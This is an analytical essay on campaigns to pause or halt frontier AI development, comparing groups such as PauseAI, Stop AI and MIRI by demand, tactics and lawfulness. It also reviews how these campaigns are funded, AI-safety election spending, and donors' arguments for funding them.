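ControlAI, which grew out of the AI start-up Conjecture in 2023, also wants governments to prohibit superintelligence. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* describes its work as an "inside game" of advertising and lobbying. ControlAI organises no demonstrations. It flew a blimp over the AI Safety Summit in 2023 and has persuaded British MPs and members of the House of Lords to sign a statement on extinction risk. Its demand is among the most radical in the field, but any trade association might use the same tactics. Neither ControlAI nor MIRI uses methods that would test a rule on lawbreaking.

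PauseAI Global is a federation of local groups that the Dutch entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma started in 2023. It wants a global halt to frontier AI development until people know how to do it safely and under democratic control. In an early version of its proposal, PauseAI (2024) called for every UN member to sign a treaty and for large training runs to require approval from an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Nobody could train a general system more powerful than GPT-4 without a guarantee of its safety, so the halt would be permanent if nobody ever learned to make such systems safe. A model would count as more powerful if it had more than 10¹² parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), needed more than 10²⁵ calculations to train, or looked likely to exceed GPT-4's abilities.

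The European Union's AI Act uses the same threshold of 10²⁵ calculations. A company whose model crosses it has to assess and reduce the model's risks, but doesn't need a regulator's permission to train it. The proposal was therefore much stricter than the Act, which was the strictest policy of its day. It has since moved further from industry practice, because GPT-4 dates from 2023 and every leading model now exceeds it. The proposed limit would once have frozen progress, but it would now forbid companies to train models weaker than the ones people already use.

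PauseAI has softened its wording over time. By February 2025 it was asking for a "temporary" pause on the most powerful general systems, and its headline demand no longer mentioned GPT-4 (PauseAI, 2025). In the charter it adopted in March 2026, PauseAI calls for a pause until binding international safety standards are in place and says it does not want to stop AI permanently (PauseAI, 2026). This condition is easier to meet, since governments could agree on standards before researchers had solved the technical problem.

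PauseAI Global has the most detailed rules of the seven groups. Under its published code, protesters pledge to avoid violence, including verbal aggression, to obey all applicable laws, and to follow police instructions unless these conflict with their rights or safety. A wider code bans threats in all the group's spaces, and PauseAI can respond to a breach with anything from a quiet word to a permanent ban and a referral to the authorities. In 2024 the group's leaders said they were not considering even sit-ins for now, and one called their methods "very moderate", according to ReadWrite's *'Pause AI' protestors are fighting to put AI development on hold* (2024). At least one member said in an online discussion that they did not think a sit-in would be too disruptive.

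PauseAI US is a separate organisation under Holly Elmore, an evolutionary biologist. It campaigns for an international treaty to pause frontier AI, holds protests, and brings volunteers to Washington to lobby Congress. According to *Reflections on PauseCon 2026*, its requests in spring 2026 included a treaty with China to halt frontier AI, public statements about extinction risk, and support for the AI Risk Evaluation Act, a bill already before Congress. One lobbying trip could therefore include both a radical demand and a fairly ordinary one. PauseAI US says on its donation page that it expects most of its benefit to come from making moderate measures more feasible, even without a treaty. Elmore rejects lawbreaking. She told Sharon Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, that she had "kicked out" the two future founders of Stop AI for wanting to use illegal civil disobedience.

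Stop the AI Race organises marches in San Francisco. Its organiser, Michaël Trazzi, announced one in March to ask the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI whether they would stop developing new frontier models if every other major laboratory credibly did the same (*Michaël Trazzi's Quick takes*, 2026). The organisers described the March event as peaceful and nonviolent. By July Trazzi wanted a commitment, because a chief executive who only "expects" to stop has promised nothing. The writer Robin Sloan joined a march because the demand was clear and the companies could conceivably meet it. In September Trazzi called on San Francisco's mayor and board of supervisors to declare an AI emergency and enforce a halt in the city. This demand was much more radical than the one six months earlier, though the tactic was still a march. A conditional promise requires little of a company until its rivals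 agree, whereas an emergency order would take effect whatever they did.

Pull the Plug combines a milder demand with rougher tactics. Harry Atkinson, who used to work in film, and Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion, set it up in Britain at the end of 2025, according to Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!*. On its website, the group calls on the government to fund citizens' assemblies on AI and carry out their decisions, and says it does not want to pull the plug on AI itself. Governments rarely bind themselves to the decisions of ordinary people, but as a demand about AI this is modest, because the assemblies could decide to change very little. If the government refuses, the group threatens to hold an assembly of its own.

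Members of Pull the Plug have also interrupted industry events. In autumn 2026, three of them entered a London hotel where an Nvidia executive was due to address a dinner. Two unfurled a banner and shouted until people wrestled them out of the room, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug*. Another member climbed on a chair at a conference to give a speech. According to the Turkish report *Londra'da yapay zeka etkinliği, Pull the Plug eylemiyle kesintiye uğradı*, she also wanted a temporary halt to some AI activities, which goes beyond the group's official demand. English law makes it an offence to trespass to disrupt a lawful activity, so stunts like these can be hard to place on the lawfulness axis. The group's marches are easier to place. It held its first march with PauseAI in February 2026, and PauseAI promised that the march would be legal and that the organisers would liaise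 with the police.

Stop AI, which Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter founded in 2024, wants a permanent ban on superintelligence and regularly breaks the law as a tactic. Police arrested three of its protesters in February 2025 for blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices. Reichstadter went to jail that December for allegedly defying a judge's order to stay away from the company. The group removed both founders in 2025, and Kirchner had reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence. Its current leaders say they are committed to nonviolence in both actions and statements. Goldman reported that when a newcomer to the group's online forum asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned, the answer was a firm yes.

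The table shows roughly where the seven groups fall on the axes. The last column covers only what each group does or permits, because individuals can ignore its rules.

| Group | Distance of demand from policy | Disruption | Lawfulness | Harm to people or property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Very far | Low | Lawful | None |
| ControlAI | Very far | Very low | Lawful | None |
| PauseAI Global | Far | Low | Lawful, by written rule | None, by written rule |
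| PauseAI US | Far | Low | Lawful, by stated policy | None, by stated policy |
| StopTheRace | Modest in March 2026, far by September | Low | Lawful | None |
| Pull the Plug | Modest on AI itself | Medium | Marches lawful, some stunts doubtful | None |
| Stop AI | Very far | High | Often unlawful | None, by stated policy |

ControlAI and Stop AI want almost the same thing. A funder could support one and refuse the other without inconsistency if its objection is to the tactics.

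### Hard cases

In September 2025 three people went on hunger strike outside AI companies' offices, including Reichstadter at Anthropic's headquarters. Fasting on a public pavement is usually lawful and doesn't stop staff from getting to work, but most people would still call it radical. The harm axis explains why if it includes harm that protesters do to themselves. This harm is less objectionable than harm to others because the protesters have chosen it, but it still matters to a funder. Paying a hunger striker's expenses could help them continue a fast they would otherwise have ended, so a funder can't treat this like paying for placards.

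Lawsuits raise the opposite problem. PauseAI US says that donations help it pursue legal strategies to slow AI, and a court order could in principle stop a company's work far more completely than a blockade. But a judge would issue that order after hearing both sides, and the company could appeal. It makes more sense to count a court-ordered shutdown as part of the campaigners' demand, and to count only what they do on their own authority as disruption. By that measure, an activist who sues to close a laboratory is making a radical demand through an ordinary tactic. Even routine legal work can be carried out in a disruptive way. In November 2025, a member of Stop AI's legal defence team served Sam Altman with a subpoena while he was on stage at a San Francisco theatre.

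Yudkowsky's article for Time in March 2023 is the most disputed case. He was responding to an open letter proposing a six-month pause, which he had not signed because he thought the proposal was too weak. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. Countries would shut down the big computer clusters, track the chips, and keep lowering the limit on computing power as training methods improved. He argued that if a country outside the agreement built a cluster, others should be willing to destroy it in an airstrike. He also thought nuclear powers should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs.

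Yudkowsky asked states to enforce an agreement and did not invite private individuals to attack anything. Transformer reported that Emile Torres, a prominent critic of effective altruism, warned in 2025 that people in the movement might start talking about military strikes or targeted killings, and mostly blamed Yudkowsky's writing. His article proposed military strikes but not targeted killings. As a tactic, publishing the magazine article was lawful and disrupted nobody.

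These strikes would differ from ordinary law enforcement, although Yudkowsky's defenders can rightly point out that every law depends on force in the end. Police normally enforce a country's laws against people who live under them, whereas the strikes would hit a country that had never accepted the treaty. They would probably be illegal under the UN Charter without the Security Council's approval. On the harm axis, a funder should therefore consider the harm a policy would do if governments adopted it, as well as any harm campaigners do themselves. By that test the article is much more radical than PauseAI's proposal, which relies on inspections, chip tracking and whistleblowers.

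The question of state force also came up when PauseAI Global broke with PauseAI US in 2026. PauseAI Global argued that attacks on people's character conflict with its commitment to nonviolence. In the comments on *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*, one participant said that Elmore had called for a "Nuremberg Trial" of all AI company employees, and considered this a call for indirect violence by the state. Another replied that courts exist to punish people who endanger others. The reply fits the axes better, because harsh words do no physical harm and a sentence after a fair trial is no more violent than any other criminal penalty. But the comparison with Nuremberg is a problem, because some defendants there faced charges that no law had defined when they acted, and training a large model is legal today. Demanding that people be punished for it retroactively would be far more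 radical than demanding a ban from now on.

### Pausing and pacing

In 2023, PauseAI's first protesters were on the fringe for asking the AI industry to slow down. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter urging Washington to back an international framework that could slow AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, as Zvi noted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. In September, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed to "pace the frontier".

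A pause means halting the training of more capable systems, usually under an international agreement that governments enforce. Pacing means controlling the speed of development, and the July letter asks for a way to do this without setting a specific speed. The companies also want every competitor to slow down at the same time, with governments checking that they do. Experts cited by Fortune (2026) say a company that slowed down alone would risk falling behind less careful rivals.

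Strict pacing can delay dangerous AI for longer than a short pause. Suppose companies would reach a dangerous level of capability in two years at their current speed. At half speed, they would reach it in four years. If they stopped for six months and then resumed at full speed, they would reach it in two and a half. A pause that lasts until someone proves the systems safe might delay it for longer than either. The bigger difference is that pacing lets companies continue unless there is a reason to slow them down, while the kind of pause that PauseAI wants would stop them until there is good reason to let them continue.

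A conditional pause, in which a company agrees to stop if all the others do, combines the two ideas. At its February march, PauseAI asked chief executives to support this in principle, with independent auditors checking each company and country. According to PauseAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had already told an interviewer that he would. Trazzi also blurred the two terms in his September announcement, asking San Francisco to enforce "a pause" in one sentence and "a full pacing" in another. Other campaigners have kept the distinction. Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* quotes a marcher who wanted an "immediate moratorium" on training larger systems.

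Some people doubt the companies' endorsements. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, complained that the companies "could just stop". Other critics suspect that the large laboratories want rules that would keep out smaller competitors. The head of Meta opposed tight controls. A company risks little by promising to slow down if everyone else does when nobody expects everyone else to agree. The endorsements are therefore better evidence of what people can now say in public than of what the companies will do.

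Politicians' reactions have changed in a similar way. The podcaster Liron Shapira, who volunteers for PauseAI US, says that congressional staff on one call flatly ruled out a treaty to halt AI development. A few weeks later an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned with a public warning that superintelligence could kill everyone. Staff then asked Shapira's group how much the United States should spend on its AI safety institute. The subject had become respectable, but a treaty was still a long way off.

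Calling for a slowdown is therefore no longer a radical opinion, at least within the industry. It is still radical as policy, because no government has created the enforceable system proposed in the July letter, and Donald Trump wants the companies to police themselves. A treaty that halts frontier development is further from both industry opinion and government policy. A funder that turns down a group for wanting to slow AI is rejecting a position that OpenAI and Anthropic have endorsed, though neither company has endorsed an immediate halt.

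## Which campaigns against AI development have been funded

Slowing AI down became a respectable cause in 2026, but volunteer groups campaigning for a halt still struggled to raise sums that were tiny by large funders' standards. PauseAI's British branch, for example, had no money beyond the end of June 2026, when PauseAI Global could no longer pay for it. A reader commenting on *One year of PauseAI UK* asked whether the branch had a month to find £25,000. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August, roughly 10,000 times that amount.

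### Grants to MIRI and PauseAI

MIRI has had far more support from an EA funder. In its 2025 round, SFF recommended $1,607,000 for MIRI. MIRI wants one of the most radical policies in the field, so a radical demand doesn't rule out funding for a group, at least when a few enthusiasts can decide on a grant. MIRI also researches how countries could enforce a halt, so SFF was probably putting less than the full amount into public campaigning.

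PauseAI's largest funder is the Future of Life Institute, according to Goldman. The institute organised the 2023 open letter for a six-month pause, so it already agreed with much of what PauseAI wanted. PauseAI Global also passes money on to national groups. This helps new branches start, but if PauseAI Global runs short, a branch can be left with nothing, as nearly happened in Britain.

Even if all of MIRI's grant counts as campaigning, it equals less than 0.3 percent of the $570 million that Manifund counted for AI safety in 2025. Campaigns' total share is higher, because this figure excludes funding for ControlAI and Stop AI and whatever MIRI and PauseAI raised elsewhere. But they would have needed $11.4 million, or seven grants of that size, to reach even 2 percent.

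### What funders want, and what critics infer

Jaan Tallinn, SFF's main donor, has said more clearly than most funders that he wants governments to restrict AI. The priorities he has listed include liability laws, an off-switch and a speed limit. Liability laws would make companies pay for the harm their systems cause, which gives them a reason to be careful but still lets them decide whether to build. An off-switch would let someone shut down systems that are already running. A speed limit is close to what the companies now call pacing. None of these measures is a moratorium, though a government would need some of the same powers to enforce a moratorium.

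Tallinn's priorities only partly determine which campaigns get his money, because SFF's recommenders have their own views and applicants face strong competition. Zvi found more high-quality applications in 2025 than the year before, many from organisations whose funding needs were outgrowing what SFF could give. SFF may therefore turn down a campaign only because other applications were better.

The grants that the other large funders have made don't reliably show what they think of pause campaigns, because small groups can miss out for practical reasons. Longview's usual minimum grant of $200,000 is about six times what PauseAI UK seemed to need. The Long-Term Future Fund made smaller grants but has closed, and Coefficient's shortage of staff time counts against small applicants. One commentator concluded from PauseAI US's difficulty raising money that the major funders were not very keen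 on it, but withdrew the point after Holly Elmore, who runs the group, responded.

All of this is also consistent with a funder actively disliking protest. But a gap in a funder's grants could have several causes, so a critic who claims that Coefficient or Longview has a policy against pause campaigns needs a statement from the funder. Ordinary effective altruists may be more sympathetic to these campaigns than the institutions are. In one year's online vote on where to send donations, PauseAI ranked very well but narrowly missed a share of the money.

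### What the PauseAI groups offer donors

In her pitch for PauseAI US, Holly Elmore emphasises local volunteers. Alongside its treaty campaign, the organisation pushes for federal and state safeguards. It recruits people who know something about AI governance to spend five to ten unpaid hours a week running local groups, which press their own representatives. On the Future of Life Institute's *Holly Elmore* page, she says she founded the organisation after the 2023 letter because nobody was trying this approach.

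Elmore reasons that legislators listen to constituents, and that a constituent who has studied AI can help an office that knows little about it. She also thinks very few groups lobby on AI purely in the public interest. She told Shapira in *Holly Elmore Picks a FIGHT With Eliezer Yudkowsky!?* that congressional offices were much more receptive than before when her volunteers visited about four days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, and that some wanted help understanding possible legislation. Her group had been preparing basic lessons on AI risk and now had to answer detailed questions about bills.

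That account comes from an interview the group's director gave to one of its volunteers, and Coxon's warning probably did more to change minds in Congress than anything PauseAI US did that week. Elmore can still argue that funders should pay for such groups before they seem necessary, because nobody could have recruited and trained a national network of volunteers in four days. A donor who accepts this argument is paying partly for readiness and may see few results until the next shock.

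PauseAI Global argues in its 2026 appeal for support, *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, that building a movement for a global pause is achievable, has a high expected value and will probably be decisive. It thinks people misjudge the odds when they say humanity can't create enough political will for an enforceable pause, given the incentives to keep building, the possibly short time left, and a public that has only begun to notice the problem.

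Support has helped PauseAI's Australian branch in a more modest way. One volunteer spent about six hours drafting his first email to a politician, then went to the meeting badly prepared and left demoralised. The branch now gives newcomers sample emails and compares the replies they get. An experienced volunteer can join a newcomer's first meeting or go in their place. Advice and materials from PauseAI Global helped make this possible, so a small amount of central spending can save volunteers a lot of time.

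The Australian branch also estimated that about half of the people who join care much less about extinction than about other problems with AI, such as data centres. It tries to steer its conversations with politicians back to extinction. But a donor who cares only about that risk will partly be paying to organise people whose main concern is something else.

In the comments on *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, one participant passed on a related worry that if amateurs build a large public following, more skilled political operators may take it over. For example, AI companies could set up a sham self-regulatory body and use it to block their competitors' research while continuing their own. PauseAI replied that a clear demand, a nonpartisan approach and good organisation would make this much harder, and that it needed money to hire people who could build such a movement.

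If PauseAI is right, the objection is partly a reason to make a larger grant. SFF's recommenders draw curves on which each further dollar does less good, but this might not hold for a protest movement. A grant big enough to attract a crowd but too small to organise it might be worse than no grant, and a funder who made a small grant as a test would learn little about the effect of a large one.

### Gates's claim that grassroots groups lack money

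In *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, Gates (25 November 2026) argued that grassroots organisations had been "very underfunded" compared with the rest of AI safety. The claim covered both 501(c)(3) groups, which are US charities with tight limits on political work, and 501(c)(4) groups, which may lobby freely. Gates called grassroots advocacy arguably the most underfunded part of the field, given its urgency and how much it could achieve.

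Gates also described how a lack of money could make a group look worse than it is. People who expect to run out of money tend to avoid ambitious plans, even when they have a chance to do something important. A funder might then see a cautious group with few achievements and decide that it doesn't deserve more. To break this cycle, someone has to fund the group before it has proved itself. But a weak group will also blame a lack of money, and a funder can't tell from a group's record whether that is the real reason.

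Gates thinks there is probably little time left to slow AI down, and that money would be useful within weeks rather than months. A full SFF round is far too slow for that. SFF's speculation grants and Manifund's regrantors are faster, but even a large regrant would cover only something like PauseAI UK's apparent shortfall, not a national campaign.

Gates's evidence calls for caution because the groups themselves wrote most of the summaries in the post, and nobody independently verified their claims. An anonymous author helped put the post together. Gates used to work full-time in grassroots advocacy and founded one such group, Humans in Control. *Announcing Humans in Control* describes a plan for volunteers to ask presidential candidates of both parties what they would do about AI. With this background, Gates is well informed about the groups but also sympathetic to them. Gates disclosed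 all of this and described many of the views in the post as lightly held.

If "underfunded" means that grassroots groups get much less money than researchers, Gates is almost certainly right. If it means that another dollar would do more good given to them than spent elsewhere, their small budgets are only weak evidence for it, because funders may have overlooked these groups or may have considered them and found little worth funding. Telling which is true requires evidence about what the campaigns achieve.

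### A forecast about $10 million

Traders on the prediction site Manifold can bet on whether effective altruist funders will give mass activism for AI regulation more than $10 million in total between October 2023 and January 2030. In April 2025, 14 traders put the chance at 71 percent, according to Manifold's *Will mass-movement political activism for AI regulation (such as "PauseAI") get $10m+*. With so few people betting play money, this estimate could easily be wrong, and it predates the 2026 growth in funding.

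The threshold looks much lower now than it did then. Spread over the period, $10 million is about $1.6 million a year, almost exactly what SFF recommended for MIRI in 2025. It is also about half a percent of what Manifund expects funders to spend on AI safety in 2026.

The answer may depend more on which groups count as campaigning than on the funding itself. Groups that organise protests or letter-writing campaigns count, even if they want only moderate regulation, but organisations that mainly try to persuade elites do not. MIRI's books and papers would probably not count, but its planned march on Washington might. ControlAI lobbies politicians directly and also gives the public templates for writing to them, so it could be classified either way.

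The market's rules about which donors count are nearly as important. Grants from Coefficient, SFF, Longview and the Long-Term Future Fund count if they appear in public records. Personal gifts from a funder's leaders do not, even if everyone understands them as an endorsement. Money from wealthy people near the movement, such as Elon Musk, is also excluded. The rules neither include nor exclude the Future of Life Institute, PauseAI's largest funder, so its grants might not count. The market could therefore resolve to "no" even if activists have plenty of money by 2030.

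### The split between PauseAI Global and PauseAI US

In November 2025, PauseAI described itself on its website as a network that included national organisations such as PauseAI US, each running its own campaigns. In its 2026 fundraising appeal, PauseAI said that PauseAI US was a separate organisation with different leaders and a different approach. PauseAI's leaders then publicly withdrew their endorsement of PauseAI US over its attacks on people's character.

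Elmore also stresses the separation. In her October interview, she corrected Shapira when he called her the founder of PauseAI, and gave her organisation's full name and web address to avoid confusion with the PauseAI groups in other countries. She has written an essay whose title rejects the idea that rival groups in a movement should just get along. She also argues for sending AI developers to jail. A supporter of Elmore would say that what PauseAI Global considers personal attacks are fair condemnation of people who are endangering everyone.

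Elmore told Shapira that Eliezer Yudkowsky's public behaviour alienates people she needs to reach and makes her work harder. PauseAI Global has a similar complaint about Elmore. Both sides care about the movement's reputation but disagree about which behaviour harms it, so a donor can't settle the dispute by asking which side cares.

The two groups want much the same treaty, so a donor has to choose between them on other grounds. Elmore's group already has volunteers lobbying Congress. PauseAI Global supports groups in many countries but has less access to American legislators. Most of the leading AI companies are American, so a donor who dislikes Elmore's approach and gives to Global will lose some influence where it probably matters most, unless Global builds a new American branch.

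Tax status can also matter to donors. One potential donor kept most of their giving money in a donor-advised fund, an account where the money already belongs to charity but the donor recommends who receives it. PauseAI US was a convenient choice because it is a 501(c)(3). Another commenter advised anyone considering a donation to read Elmore's posts on X first, because she has said they represent the worldview her organisation wants to promote. The potential donor read them and liked many, partly because Elmore understands effective altruism but thinks independently of it.

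The shared name is a harder problem. A commenter on PauseAI Global's appeal thought that anything good one group did would improve the other's reputation, whatever disclaimers they published. Presumably anything bad would damage it. The person who recommended reading Elmore's posts said she had attacked them personally and that both groups had refused to object when asked, apparently before Global withdrew its endorsement. That critic would never give to Global while it kept the name and played down how closely the two groups had once worked together. They would also never give to PauseAI US while Elmore was there, but accepted that people with other values might reasonably do so.

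Another commenter, writing on *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*, suggested that a funder could negotiate with Elmore to hand the name over to the international organisation. This commenter saw some merit in the view that people who build dangerous AI deserve moral condemnation, but still thought the name should belong to the international organisation. A deal would end the confusion over the name, but it would also let an outside funder decide a dispute between two campaigns without the agreement of either group's members.

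### Election money

Donors worried about AI have given much larger sums to influence elections. Curi (2026) reports in *AI safety money floods into political races* that they and AI safety groups had spent $48 million on Democratic and Republican races by mid-October 2026. That is about 30 times SFF's 2025 recommendation for MIRI, though an American election cycle lasts two years. Much of the money goes through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited amounts on campaign advertising but must disclose their donors.

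| Group | Position | Money | As of |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI safety groups and donors | For regulation | $48M spent | October 2026 |
| Guardrails Alliance | For regulation | $11.7M raised | October 2026 |
| Tomorrow Together | For regulation | $4M in announced spending | October 2026 |
| Public First Action | For regulation | At least $5.5M passed to super PACs | April 2026 |
| Leading the Future and affiliates | Against strong regulation | $28.4M spent | October 2026 |

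The rows for individual safety groups may overlap with the first row, so adding them could count some money twice. The figures for Tomorrow Together and Leading the Future come from *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026).

The other super PACs are trying to counter Leading the Future. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, committed more than $100 million to it when it launched in 2025. By October 2026, its spending and remaining cash totaled about $50 million, so much of the original money was probably never paid. Brockman cancelled a second gift of $25 million after OpenAI staff objected.

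Some of the money on the safety side comes from people in or near effective altruism. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency investment fund and takes part in New York's effective altruism community, told Curi that he started giving because Leading the Future might scare politicians into silence about AI. He has supported candidates from both parties. Other donors also said they were more concerned about industry money silencing candidates than about any specific policy. A campaign for a treaty, by contrast, asks these donors to pay for one particular policy.

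Some of this money came from undisclosed donors. Public First Action is a 501(c)(4) that sends money to three super PACs, one nonpartisan, one Democratic and one Republican. In April 2026 its only disclosed donor was Anthropic, whose $20 million could not be used to influence federal elections. The $5.5 million that Public First Action had passed to the super PACs therefore came from other donors, who remained anonymous, according to Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them*. Six people had given directly to the super PACs under their own names, including Jan Leike, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, and Michael Cohen, a Berkeley researcher who gave $500,000.

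Anthropic supports regulation and has endorsed pacing, but a treaty of the kind MIRI wants would stop its main business. Election money from its staff and from people who agree with them will mostly help candidates who want rules for AI companies, while PauseAI and MIRI want those companies to stop training more capable systems.

It is also hard to tell what the money has achieved. Common Dreams' *'Stand With the People'* cites a New York Times analysis that found Leading the Future and Public First Action together spent $52.6 million on safe seats. Candidates backed by the four largest AI super PACs almost always won, but the groups often supported front-runners to gain favour with them, and front-runners usually win anyway. Some Democrats also worry that Guardrails Alliance's spending against some of their party's candidates will help elect Republicans who are less willing to regulate AI.

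Leading the Future, which is on the other side of the debate, has had a similar problem. It spent $8.2 million opposing Alex Bores in a New York congressional race, and he lost to Micah Lasher, who has since endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. It also spent $200,000 supporting Nathaniel Moran, who co-sponsors the AI Kill Switch Act. In Michigan, the Democratic nominee for the Senate, Abdul El-Sayed, has gone further, calling for a ban on superintelligent AI, a demand he shares with campaign groups that few large funders have supported.

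## The case for paying for campaigns to halt AI development

People who give money to pause campaigns don't necessarily expect a pause. Michael Dickens, a donor who publishes his reasoning each year, has written that he does not think the plan will work. He supports it because he thinks the other plans are worse. The argument for giving has five premises:

1. Advanced AI carries a serious risk of catastrophe.
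2. Safety research is unlikely to remove that risk in time.
3. An enforced pause would lower it.
4. Campaigns raise the chance of a pause, or of weaker rules that would still help.
5. These campaigns have so little money that the next dollar does more good there than elsewhere.

A donor would need to accept all five premises to justify funding these campaigns. Accepting the first three gives someone a reason to hope for a pause, but not to fund protesters. Someone who also accepts the fourth may still think the money would do more good in laboratory research. Dickens has made the fullest case for the first three premises, and PauseAI Global concentrated on the fourth in its 2026 essay on building a social movement.

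### Dickens's donations in 2024 and 2025

Dickens (2024) leaned towards longtermism for more than a decade without giving anything directly to reduce extinction risk, partly because he found the subject unpleasant. In *Where I Am Donating in 2024*, he decided that not giving had been a mistake. He reviewed 28 organisations, spending an hour or two on each, and planned to give $30,000 to PauseAI US, $5,000 to PauseAI Global and $5,000 to a small fund that tests which messages about AI risk people find convincing.

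A year later, in *Where I Am Donating in 2025*, Dickens (2025) planned to give $40,000 to PauseAI US. He now worried more about dangers that would remain even if AI systems did what their makers wanted, such as misuse, or people gradually losing influence over their own institutions. He also worried more about AI's effects on animals, which he had set aside in 2024 because he thought extinction mattered more. He reckoned that if there was even a 20 percent chance of AI serving humans well and animals badly, the problem deserved far more than its tiny share of funding. He still chose to fund pause campaigns, partly because a pause would also give people more time to work on that problem.

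He became more confident in some of his other views. In 2024 he had only guessed that protests worked. In April 2025 he read the best studies he could find and became fairly confident that peaceful demonstrations help, though the good evidence was about nationwide protests, not small ones. He found the evidence on disruptive protest mixed. He also became more confident in a moratorium, because he saw it as the best way to handle the dangers he had started to worry about. He also noticed that PauseAI US organises letters to Congress, which he had missed the first time and now thinks could be the most important thing it does.

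The weakest part of Dickens's case is his ranking of pause advocacy above the alternatives. He admits, "I don't have a strong argument for why I believe this." Donors who share his pessimism about the alternatives will probably agree with him, but his posts offer less to persuade those who are more hopeful about research or ordinary regulation.

### How large the risk is

Dickens puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at around 50 percent. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist, has estimated a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI wipes out humanity, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. In surveys, AI researchers' estimates average about 10 percent, but they vary enormously, and the researchers who reply may not be typical.

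Marcus Abramovitch, a critic of PauseAI, argued in Eevee's thread *What are some criticisms of PauseAI?* (2024) that the group's position makes sense only if extinction is very likely and an indefinite pause is the only way to prevent it. He thought people who put the risk above 90 percent were as badly calibrated as those certain that AI will go brilliantly. Greg Colbourn, who has called for a moratorium, replied that even a 1 percent chance of killing everyone would be intolerable in any other industry.

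Another participant, Matrice Jacobine, answered that regulators of those industries work from measured failure rates, while the figures for AI are personal guesses. The distinction is fair, but it doesn't excuse the companies, because nobody can measure the failure rate of a technology that could fail catastrophically only once. Guesses are the only estimates available, and most of them are well above 1 percent.

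Colbourn is right that a small risk can justify a pause, but a smaller risk also limits how much good a pause can do, because a pause can't remove more risk than there is. A pause that cuts the risk by 10 percentage points would remove a fifth of it if the risk is 50 percent. If the risk is only 10 percent, the pause would have to eliminate it entirely to achieve the same cut, which is much harder to believe.

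### Whether research will be enough

Dickens compared donating to alignment research with voting, because a donation prevents disaster only if the field would otherwise have fallen just short, as a vote changes an election only if the result would otherwise be a tie. His median guess was that solving alignment would cost $100 billion and that the world would spend $1 billion. Both figures were very uncertain, so there was still some chance that they would be close enough for a donation to make the difference between success and failure.

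Dickens built a rough model comparing policy work with research, in which policy work was about three times as cost-effective. With somewhat more pessimistic inputs, the ratio rose above 1,000. Research was more cost-effective if the chance of solving alignment without government help was close to even. Dickens said that the numbers were made up and that he had decided where to give before he built the model, so it can't count as separate evidence for his conclusion, though it shows what the conclusion depends on.

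His estimate of AI safety spending is out of date. Funders expect to commit $1.85 billion to the field in 2026, by Manifund's count, though that includes policy and training. The gap between what the field spends and what it needs may be much narrower than he assumed, but it could still be enormous, since nobody knows whether $100 billion is roughly the amount needed.

A commenter on the 2024 post argued that a campaign could win several useful laws and still do more harm than good. In the commenter's view, AI companies may soon have huge numbers of AI systems able to do research, and the outcome could depend on whether executives assign 10 or 20 percent of them to alignment. Executives will assign more if they see safety as something their peers respect than if they see it as a cause championed by people who hate them. One reply was that this assumes alignment is fairly easy, progress is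 gradual, and executives are open to persuasion. The commenter thought the last assumption was obviously true, because the companies already have alignment teams and must already argue about their budgets.

The same commenter wanted to prepare a pause campaign for later, when AI was visibly speeding up its own development and the danger was easier to see. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, thinks AI systems across the industry have begun helping to build their successors. If he is right, the time to start the campaign may have come by the commenter's own standard, although the worry about offending executives remains.

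### What a pause would do

Dickens prefers a ban to milder regulation because nobody knows how to write rules that would make superintelligent AI safe. A law can require companies to test their models but not to use a safety method that doesn't exist. A pause would give researchers time to find one.

Abramovitch objected that most regulation already slows AI down and has other benefits. A register of chips would show the government who could train a dangerous model, and mandatory testing might catch one before release. Colbourn answered that none of this matters unless developers have to stop when a model fails a test. The two positions overlap, since a testing rule that can halt a project is a conditional pause. Amodei has suggested a similar rule, under which a model that reached a set level of ability could not be taken further until its developers had shown that it was safe. He does not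 want an open-ended halt, and he thinks slowing down is worthwhile only if companies use the time to improve their safeguards.

**Lost benefits.** In Eevee's thread, Matthew Barnett argued that delaying AI would delay cures, economic growth and better lives for billions of people. He would not accept a five-year delay to lower existential risk by 0.001 percentage points. He might campaign for a pause himself if the delay lowered the risk by 10 points, but he found a reduction that large implausible.

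About 60 million people die each year, so about 300 million would die during a five-year pause, or 3.75 percent of the world's 8 billion people. Even if AI would have saved every one of them, which is far too generous an assumption, a pause that cut the chance of human extinction by more than 3.75 percentage points would save more people alive today than would die because of the delay. If AI would have prevented a tenth of those deaths, the threshold falls to less than 0.4 points. This calculation leaves out the poverty and illness that AI might have relieved, which would raise the threshold, and everyone not yet born, which would lower it a great deal for a longtermist. Barnett's figure of 10 points is well above the threshold on either assumption and his figure of 0.001 is far below it, so he and the campaigners mostly disagree about how much a pause would reduce the risk of extinction.

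Dickens accepts that a pause might be hard to end even after researchers had solved the problem, as America's strict rules on nuclear power were. He thinks the risk is worth taking, and doubts that a bad rule would survive for, say, a thousand years. But even a pause that lasted fifty years too long would do far more harm than the five-year delay in Barnett's example.

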